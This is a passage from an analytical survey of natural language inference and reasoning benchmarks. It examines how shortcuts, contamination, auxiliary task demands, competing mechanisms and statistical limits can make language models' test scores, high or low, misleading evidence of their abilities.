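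Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis took these drops to mean that systems had learned the patterns of reasoning in particular datasets rather than inference in general. The drops between SNLI and MultiNLI give that view some support, at least for models like ESIM. The SICK results support it much less, because a person trained on SNLI's labels might also do badly on SICK until someone explained the difference.

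### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, avoided most of these problems by staying close to SNLI. They took premises from its training set and replaced a single word or short phrase, so that "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". They used only replacement words that occurred in that set, and told the people checking the labels to assume that both sentences described the same event. People found the new items easier, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

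ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and an older model from 84.7% to 51.9%. ESIM's accuracy depended heavily on whether it had seen the two words in a contradiction before:

| Training contradictions containing the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM got 96.1% of the items about colours right but only 3.3% of those about planets, which SNLI's captions seldom mention. A person who knows that Mars and Venus are different planets doesn't need to have seen them contrasted. ESIM scored 99.7% on synonyms, but Glockner and colleagues suspected that it was responding to how similar the two sentences were rather than to the meanings of the words.

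The overall scores are less useful than this pattern, because about 87% of the new items are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system tested, including one that scored 85.8% just by looking up the two words in WordNet, a database of word relations.

KIM, a neural network that used WordNet, lost only five points on the new items. But it did about as badly as the other models when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained it on one corpus and tested it on another. Better knowledge of word relations had fixed one weakness without making KIM better at inference in general.

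### A shortcut in a test of deduction

The models in those experiments are all old. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of formal deduction, gives better evidence about recent ones. A program generates its arguments and fills them with randomly chosen statements. One item has the premises that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, that if relics are artifacts then fertilizers contain phosphorus, and that if dogs can bark then fertilizers contain phosphorus. The system must decide whether "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true (the correct answer here), false or uncertain, which are in effect the three NLI labels.

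The program generates questions in a way that leaves two clues to the answer. A "true" or "false" question uses the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its statement always occurs in the premises, while an "uncertain" question uses a statement from elsewhere. Because most conclusions are not negated, a question phrased as a denial is more likely to be false. A simple rule scores 71.8% by answering "uncertain" when the premises don't mention the statement, and otherwise "false" if the question is a denial and "true" if it isn't. Using the program's own record of which statements are the same, the rule scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested.

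Chen and colleagues tested whether the models' scores depended on these clues by rescoring the models on the items where the rule gives the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | All items | Items the rule gets wrong | Change | "True" and "false" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 83.2 | −5.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.8 | −8.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 66.2 | −14.6 | 74.2 |
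| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 55.1 | −10.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 49.1 | −15.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8 | 55.1 | −2.7 | 52.4 |
| People | 73.0 | 77.8 | +4.8 | 67.9 |

The rule would score 0% on the items it gets wrong, so GPT-5.5, whose score fell 5.6 points on those items, must get most of its answers some other way. The drop may not come from losing the shortcut. The rule is right about most of the "uncertain" items, so the items it gets wrong are mainly "true" and "false" ones, which every model found harder. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points lower on the items the rule gets wrong than on "true" and "false" items generally.

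The weaker models' results are more mixed than shortcuts alone would predict. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B scored much lower on the items the rule gets wrong than they did overall, but slightly higher than they did on "true" and "false" items in general. Easy "uncertain" items seem to have raised their overall scores more than guesses based on denials did. Llama 3 8B lost only 2.7 points, half as much as GPT-5.5, but this small drop is not impressive because the model was already wrong on more than 40% of the items.

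The human figures come from 18 people who answered seven questions each, so the rise in their score is based on a few dozen answers at most. Still, the rise gives no sign that they were using the rule.

This control rules out one explanation of GPT-5.5's score. The items could still contain a subtler pattern that nobody has noticed, and because the generating program is public, a developer could train a model on items from the same templates. However, GPT-5.5 still scored about 84% on the largest arguments, which combine six or seven inferences. A rule based only on surface wording would not work well on those unless the wording happened to reveal the answer. GPT-5.5 can therefore probably do deductions of this type, but the test covers only "not", "or" and "if ... then", with no words like "every" or "most".

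### Background knowledge in place of deduction

A system can also answer correctly because it already knows that the conclusion is true. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 questions from three benchmarks without the premises. It scored 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, which has four-option questions from the Chinese civil service exam, where chance is 25%. It scored 40.0% on FOLIO, which has deduction problems based on Wikipedia, where chance is 33.3%. One FOLIO question is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which many people could answer without the premises. On JustLogic, GPT-4 scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance.

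*DivLogicEval* (2025) tried to separate logic from other ways of answering by telling GPT-3.5 to do its best "without performing any logical reasoning". On one of the paper's measures, the model's score on ReClor, a set of questions from American graduate admissions tests, rose from 32.1 to 35.0. Its score on the paper's own benchmark, which uses deliberately counterintuitive statements, fell from 16.4 to 15.8. The paper concludes that its benchmark relies more on logical reasoning than ReClor and LogiQA do.

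This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't switch an ability off, as the paper partly acknowledges. GPT-3.5 may have reasoned anyway, or it may have given shorter answers with fewer chances to go wrong. The changes are also small, and GPT-3.5 was a poor reasoner by current standards. Still, the result suggests that GPT-3.5's attempts at explicit logic contributed little to its ReClor score. The experiment with missing premises is more convincing, since a model can't deduce anything from premises it hasn't seen.

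### Test items in the training data

A model's training data may have included the test items and their answers, which researchers call contamination. One way to check is to search the training text for the items, but leading developers mostly keep that text private. Another is to give the model a premise and a label and see whether it reproduces the original hypothesis word for word. An exact match means the item was almost certainly in the training data, though a model that doesn't produce one may still have retained the label. A third method is to compare scores on published items with scores on new ones of the same kind. This is easy for JustLogic, whose program can generate a new test at any time, but much more expensive when people have to write and label the sentences.

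The risk that a prompted model was trained on the same items used to test it is particularly high for MultiNLI. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers such as Min and colleagues report scores on the development set, whose labels anyone can download.

Mistakes in an answer key offer another way to check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the key would repeat them. Madaan and colleagues rescored Llama 3.1 70B for a different purpose and found that it agreed more often with the majority of 100 new voters than with the official labels. If it had been reproducing stored labels, it should have agreed more often with the official ones. Wholesale recall is also an unlikely explanation for the MultiNLI scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, because both are below 75%.

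None of this rules out contamination in the models that score close to 90%, and these checks would miss a milder form of it. A model trained on many labelled pairs from MultiNLI's training set could learn the annotators' labelling habits without memorizing any test items. Its "prompted" score would then include some of the advantage of fine-tuning.

### When a shortcut counts against an ability

People use shortcuts too, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some then answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that he played while the violin gathered dust. Their mistake is very similar to accepting a hypothesis because it appears as an unbroken stretch of the premise.

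People's errors on HANS looked different from the models'. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate when the answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), while nearly all of BERT's errors were wrong answers of "entailment". Word overlap therefore probably doesn't explain most of the workers' errors, though inattention might.

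The more important difference is what happens when a shortcut fails. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 may still be able to multiply. If they can also work out 17 × 18, they can multiply and recalled the first answer just to save effort. If they can't, their correct answer to 7 × 8 was poor evidence that they could multiply. Similarly, a shortcut counts against a system's ability to draw inferences when the system has nothing better to fall back on. BERT trained on MultiNLI had nothing better when tested on the swapped sentences, whereas GPT-5.5 did have something better on JustLogic.

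It also matters whether a cue is a good reason for the answer. JustLogic's rule is partly sound, because "uncertain" is the right answer when the premises never mention a statement. Guessing "false" because the question is phrased as a denial isn't justified. Ravuru and Srivastava make a related distinction about film reviews, where a word like "terrible" is correlated with a negative verdict because it expresses one.

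In NLI, a system can use the same word to draw an inference or as a shortcut to the label. "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about two dogs in a field partly because dogs are animals. A system that connects "animals" with "dogs" has drawn part of the inference, but it gets the same full marks on this item as one that doesn't make that connection and answers "entailment" because hypotheses containing "animals" usually have that label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting all the easy items would remove genuine inferences like this one.

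## What else can produce a low score

A system can also score badly on a test despite having the ability the test targets. Such a false fail is as misleading as a false pass, but language model researchers have given it less attention.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion, when tiredness or distraction may interfere. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines.

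*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or a competent student panics and fails.

Psychologists who study people recognize that someone can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models ask whether a model that passed really has the ability, but seldom whether a model that failed might have it too. Millière and Rathkopf suspect the motive is a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but they doubt that one bias is a good way to correct another.

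*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a tendency to expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. This double standard is easy to apply to NLI. When some French speakers got the FraCaS problem about Dumbo and Mickey wrong, the natural explanation was that they had been distracted, not that they couldn't reason. A researcher could avoid the double standard by discounting some errors by both people and models, or by counting the errors of both under matched conditions.

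A defender who appeals to ideal conditions can excuse any failure by saying that something got in the way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly limits such excuses by arguing that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with having the ability. A merely possible excuse is not an equally good explanation. A good explanation should predict something further, such as a higher score once researchers remove the supposed obstacle.

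### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count such a demand as genuine only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. In NLI, knowing to answer "neutral" when you mean "neither" is independent of drawing inferences, but understanding the word "every" is not.

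Developmental psychologists have long worried about such demands, because young children often fail a complicated version of a task and pass a simpler one. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands lower the scores of weaker language models more than those of stronger ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned, on two versions of each of four tasks.

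| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Give the right option a higher probability than the others |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the right word a high probability as the continuation |
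| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people answer that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The link between size and gap was statistically significant for digit patterns (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for the tempting problems, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the ability was detectable earlier with the less demanding version.

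Guessing may explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that hasn't learned the pattern will sometimes choose the right option by luck but will hardly ever write the right digits that way. Small models would therefore show a large gap between choosing and writing even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing gets 50% on both versions, but its result is only just significant.

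By these standards, asking a model for an NLI label is a demanding test. Those demands seem to explain why Phi-4-mini failed on MultiNLI when the prompt held only one example. A less demanding version is hard to design. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. That works for grammar, because a model that has learned the grammar should find the correct sentence more probable. But after a caption about two dogs running through a field, "They are chasing a stick" may be a more probable next sentence than "There are animals outdoors", although only the second follows from the caption.

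People can also disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must change one string of letters in the same way that another was changed. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. The reply is convincing if a model's score recovers once it can count with code, but not otherwise.

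### Instructions and practice

Comparisons with people are unfair if only the people get help with the task. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. Millière and Rathkopf recount how Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no guidance. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

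The examples may have taught the models a skill they had lacked, but the people's training may have done the same for them, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer the original comparison. NLI comparisons often have the same flaw. The workers who provided the human baselines for SuperGLUE had guidelines and practice, whereas many prompts for models don't explain the labels.

### Room to work out the answer

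A language model can do only a fixed amount of computation before producing the next word, so it may fail a problem that it could solve by writing out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer directly.

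Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, measured how much this matters for nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". They wrote 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences describe plausible events, and half describe odd ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's percentage accuracy on the most deeply nested sentences, with and without reasoning before the answer.

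| Questions | Sentences | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plausible | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Easy | Implausible | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium | Plausible | 55.7 | 84.1 |
| Medium | Implausible | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard | Plausible | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard | Implausible | 15.6 | 60.8 |

The easy questions are about things like what the dog did. When Claude answered them directly, it did 38 points worse on the implausible sentences, which suggests that it was relying on what usually happens instead of on the grammar. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to less than three points. The direct-answer scores alone could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that Claude couldn't follow the structure of such sentences.

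Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences with a single nested clause fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with reasoning. When asked how many people or things a sentence mentioned, models sometimes reached the right number and then abandoned it after further reasoning.

The questions themselves may partly explain the scores of about 60% on hard questions, which Madhusudan and colleagues think reflect a basic limit on processing structure. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one hard question asks about the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the official answer is "none". A reader who answers that the dog barked is marked wrong. When models answered directly, they got only 14.8% of questions of this kind right for plausible sentences, and some of their errors may have come from misunderstanding the question. People also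 find the sentences hard. In a small pilot, 24 volunteers were 39% accurate on plausible sentences with three nested clauses.

A model can score low even when it reasons before answering. Grok 4.7 did so on MultiNLI, perhaps because of how it interpreted the labels.

### A competing mechanism

A model can score low even though it contains a mechanism that works, because another mechanism may override it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method for finding the answers, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

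Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for something similar in six open language models. They wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same words without "not". Each pair came with two candidate answers, one right for each version. A model passed an item if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other, so random guessing would score 50%.

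| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | Accuracy with negation, some attention disabled | Shift in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 97.5 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 95.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 97.8 |

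All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifted probability towards the correct answer for the negated sentence. The shift was nearly always in the right direction, but often too small to change the model's answer.

Zhou and colleagues suspected the attention modules in the later layers, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These modules seemed to make words associated with the named category more likely, such as "frog" for "amphibian", with or without "not" before it. When the researchers disabled them from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 points.

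They conclude that the models can process negation but that other mechanisms overshadow this ability. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the models probably have a partial grasp of negation that a shortcut often overrides. The best accuracy after the change was 68.7%, still far below the scores without negation, and the researchers inflated the result by reporting the best-performing layer for each model. A shift in the right direction also shows only that the negation had some effect. Their detailed examination of Llama and Mistral is more persuasive. In over 80% of examples, the middle layers promoted ideas related to the negated phrase, such as solids for "not gas".

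Whether this partial grasp counts as an ability of the whole model is less clear. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes someone who reliably gets lost in Toronto because they line up the compass on an accurate map the wrong way round. The example shows that consistent failure doesn't prove the relevant information is missing. But we wouldn't say the person can find their way around Toronto, at least until they turn the map round.

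### Gaps in the training data

A fine-tuned model may fail on a certain kind of sentence simply because its training data contained too few examples of it. To check for this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed taking a model that has failed a challenge test, training it further on a few items from that test, and measuring its accuracy on both the challenge test and the original one.

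| Result of the extra training | How Liu and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | The model has a more basic weakness |
| The score on the original test falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because of different label proportions or artifacts |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) gave ESIM and a simpler network, both already trained on MultiNLI, further training on small samples from tests designed by Naik and colleagues. Two of the tests added a pointless phrase to each hypothesis, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". Neither phrase changes the correct answer, but both lowered accuracy considerably. After training on just 100 such items, ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy on each test and still did well on MultiNLI. Similar training on items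 with misspelled words helped little, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual letters.

Training on 100 items from a test of numerical reasoning was enough for ESIM to recover completely on that test, but its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped. The model probably learned simple rules, since it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three such rules could score over 80% on the test. For example, 35% of the test's hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

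Recovery after inoculation therefore does not prove that the model has the ability. Even in the cases that Liu and colleagues blame on the training data, ESIM may have learned only to ignore a fixed phrase. Failure to recover is also inconclusive, because more examples might have worked. A stronger model can also give mixed results. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar experiment with RoBERTa on inferences from tables of facts. Training on 100 to 300 altered items raised its accuracy on the altered tests but lowered it on the originals.

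### Old models and selected items

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against treating the failures of weak or outdated systems as limits of current ones. Bowman, who had earlier led the work on SNLI, cites a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to reading passages. The score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same test, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

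Timing is part of the problem, because careful studies of a model's weaknesses take longer than announcements of its successes. Bowman sampled ten such studies from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Newer models could have given very different results. On SuperGLUE's pronoun test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa was nearly always right. Literature reviews will therefore tend to compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, as happened with the 2026 verdict based on BERT and Llama-2.

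Bowman's warning doesn't justify assuming, without a new test, that newer models have overcome the old problems. Researchers had reported trouble with negation in BERT by 2020, and Zhou and colleagues still found it in Qwen3.

Wrong and disputed labels can also give a good system a low score, and the effect is worse when researchers keep only the items that a model gets wrong. Even a careful person will disagree with the majority on some NLI items, and Bowman points out that this person would score 0% on a test made entirely of those items. He therefore regards absolute scores on tests like ANLI as meaningless measures of ability, and criticises a paper that used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation. "Meaningless" is a little strong for ANLI, because its creators had other people confirm the labels, but a low score on it is certainly hard to interpret.

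### The argument from collapse

Gubelmann and colleagues defend the opposite view, that a sufficiently bad failure does show that a model never learned the task. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that has learned a task may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar data, but its accuracy will not collapse.
2. Judging the logical relationship between statements is the same task in every dataset.
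3. The accuracy of fine-tuned NLI models collapses on data unlike their training data.
4. So these models learned something other than the task.

Gubelmann and colleagues tested seven models on 121,500 syllogisms, which they generated from 36 patterns by filling in nationalities, jobs and hobbies. In one example, the premise is that all Germans are childcare workers and some childcare workers are fingerprint collectors. The hypothesis is that all Germans are fingerprint collectors, and the correct label is neutral. The models had scored between 81% and 89% on MultiNLI, but none got more than 10% of the neutral syllogisms right. Guessing would get about 33%. The models mostly answered "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis both contained "some" or a negation, or when neither did, and "contradiction" when only one did.

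If the datasets define their labels differently, the argument's second premise is false. Gubelmann and colleagues describe MultiNLI as a test of defeasible inference and their own dataset as a test of deduction, so they can't easily claim that the task is the same. Differing definitions are a good defence of models that did badly on SICK, which defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, but a poor one here. Nothing in the premise about the childcare workers prevents all the Germans from being collectors, so "contradiction" is wrong on either definition.

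Auxiliary demands, lack of room to reason and competing mechanisms can each make accuracy collapse in a system that has learned the task, so any of them would defeat the first premise. An awkward answer format can't explain these failures, since the models chose among the same three labels on MultiNLI. Lack of room to reason is also unlikely to explain them, because the arguments are so short. A competing mechanism is more plausible, because the rule about "some" and negation could be overriding a better method. But a model that had only the rule would give the same answers, and only examining the model's internal workings could distinguish the two cases. Without that evidence, the simpler explanation is that the models had only the rule.

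The argument still holds when the training data has a gap. The gap explains why a model hasn't learned part of the task, but even a model that could learn that part from 100 examples lacks it until it sees them. The gap does undermine the stronger claim that models of this type can't learn the task. Gubelmann and colleagues retrained two of the smaller models on about 110,000 of their syllogisms, and both then got every neutral item in a new test right. But the models' MultiNLI scores fell from about 87% to 72% and from about 81% to 38%. The researchers accept that larger models might manage both kinds of inference.

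The perfect scores may also be partly due to an easy test. In a second run, with less training data and a larger test, the retrained models got only about 60% of the neutral items right. A rule-based system that needed no retraining dropped from 89% to 23% between the two tests, so the tests must have contained different mixtures of patterns.

The age of the models doesn't invalidate the argument, but the argument applies only to models whose accuracy collapses. GPT-4o, by contrast, did fairly well on HANS. Even for the seven older models, "never learned the task" is too sweeping, since a system can learn part of a task. RoBERTa still got most of the SNLI items with misleading hypotheses right. A fairer conclusion is that these models, as trained, had not learned to recognise when a statement with "all" or "some" doesn't follow.

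### Unreliability

A low score shows that a system is unreliable under the conditions of the test, even when nobody knows the cause, provided the answer key is sound. If a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' notes, and the model often treats "no history of diabetes" as a sign of diabetes, the patients are at the same risk whether the model has no grasp of negation or understands it but follows a shortcut instead.

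The hospital's remedy depends on the cause of the low score. Staff can rewrite unclear instructions, or give the model more time to reason if it needs it. A competing mechanism is harder to fix, because most users can't disable parts of a model and may have to retrain or replace it. The hospital would then need to test the changed system on similar notes, since a change that improves results on one kind of item can worsen them on another.

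Reporting the failure in these limited terms also helps. Bowman argues that people who run a system and see it work well have little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't understand language. They may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings about harm. They would find it much harder to dismiss a report that the system misread a given share of negated notes when it was given the instructions the hospital actually uses.

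## Whether failing a test tells more than passing it

High and low scores can both mislead, but many researchers trust low scores more. This is partly because one wrong answer refutes the claim that a system always labels pairs correctly, while no finite number of right answers can prove it.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a type of test that makes such wrong answers easier to find. A contrast set is a small group of items that an expert makes by slightly editing one existing test item, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, in one item from a dataset about the order of events, an astronaut followed a normal career path "once she was picked" by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a shortcut that works on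 one will often fail on the other. The FraCaS pair about the Swede and the Scandinavian works in much the same way.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them for NLI, and tested one strong model of the time on each. For four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each. The table shows the scores out of 100.

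| Dataset | Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

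The models lost more points than people did on all four datasets. But people lost almost seven points on Quoref, so nearly half of the model's 15-point drop there may have come from edited items that were harder or less clear.

According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". They can show that a model draws the line between answers in the wrong place, but they can't confirm that the line is right, because nobody can write and label every possible edit. A model could get every edit the experts wrote right and still get another one wrong. Gardner and colleagues add that ordinary test sets and other challenge tests have the same limitation.

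Taken strictly, this would mean that no test result could ever count in a system's favour, but Gardner and colleagues don't hold to it. The IMDb model got every item right, including the original, in 78% of its contrast sets, and the PERSPECTRUM model did so in 79%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models already handled fairly well what the two datasets test. That conclusion is reasonable, so "cannot confirm" is true only if it means "cannot prove".

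### A perfect score on 300 items

Statistics can say how much a perfect score does establish. Suppose a system correctly labels all 300 items in a random sample. If its true error rate is *e*, the probability of this happening is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *e* gives

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A system with an error rate above about 1% would therefore get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so after a perfect score we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples of more than 30, which is to divide three by the number of patients. It also warns that seeing no side effects doesn't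 show that a drug can't cause them.

The usual error bar on a score doesn't reflect this uncertainty. It depends on √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of items, so it is zero when every answer is right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that an error bar of zero wrongly suggests certainty. In their simulations of less extreme scores with 100 items, the usual method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

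A single error changes the estimate little. If the system gets 299 of the 300 items right instead of all 300, the 95% upper limit on its error rate rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. The error refutes the claim that the system is always right, but it would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to use the system.

An error-free run can even be stronger evidence than a run with one error. Kaur (2026) shows this for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An error in those tests is a harmful reply, but the same calculation applies to wrong labels. The table compares two possible error rates for a system that has answered 520 items. "14 to 1" means the result is 14 times as probable under one rate as under the other.

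| Error rates compared | No errors in 520 items | One error in 520 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the first row, even the run with an error supports the lower rate, because a system with a 1% error rate would typically make about five errors. In the second row, errors are so rare that an error-free run is unsurprising at either rate, and a single error is slightly stronger evidence than an error-free run.

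These figures apply only to items drawn in the same way as the sample. A large sample of the altered SNLI items about colours, for example, would not have revealed ESIM's errors about planets. The figures also require the items to be independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about each passage, where one difficult passage can cause several errors.

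NLI tests often have this problem because programs generate many items from a few templates. If 300 items come from ten templates, and a system gets either all or none of the items from each template right, the sample is effectively ten items. The upper limit on the error rate for new templates is then about 26%, not 1%. This worry is realistic because BERT failed every item of one type on HANS.

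### When a search for shortcuts finds nothing

The same reasoning applies to checks on the benchmarks themselves. If a classifier can guess the labels from the hypotheses alone, the dataset contains artifacts. A dataset can still contain artifacts when the classifier fails, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by altering SNLI in two ways.

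For the first version, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis now appears equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses can't beat chance. A model that also sees the premise can read the label there and score 100%.

A classifier given only the premises would expose that trick, so the second version hides the label in two code words, one at the start of the premise and the other at the start of the hypothesis. The table shows which label each combination stands for.

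| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so one word alone doesn't help predict the answer. A model that uses both words can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

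Feng and colleagues then looked for patterns of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypotheses and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. The extra word therefore cut its errors by about 15%. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word seems useless to a person.

One of their examples suggests otherwise. The premise is about a boy with a toy train, the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and the extra word is "train". Trains are common toys, so the word gives a person some reason to choose entailment too. In another example, which fits their claim better, the extra word is "camera", the hypothesis says that a boy is crying, and the label is contradiction. Even here, someone might reason that children facing a camera are usually smiling. The 15% probably includes some real but weak evidence about the scene.

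JustLogic, the test of formal deduction, is a clearer case. GPT-4 did no better than chance without the premises, yet a simple rule scored 71.8%. Testing GPT-4 without the premises could not reveal this rule, because the rule depends on whether the premises mention the statement.

### What a failure refutes

The logical argument for trusting failures applies to the claim that a system is always right, a standard people don't meet either. The researchers who answered the contrast-set items scored between 5 and 27 points short of perfect. Getting a whole contrast set right is harder. The sets for BoolQ, the yes/no reading task, average nearly six items including the original. A reader who had a 95% chance of getting each item right, with unrelated errors, would get all six right only 74% of the time. If people have the abilities these tests target, then it is possible to have an ability and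 still make mistakes.

Whether a failure counts against an ability depends on what best explains it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, account best for the evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* sets out the argument from failure in this form:

1. If a system has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
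2. The system fails on one such task.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

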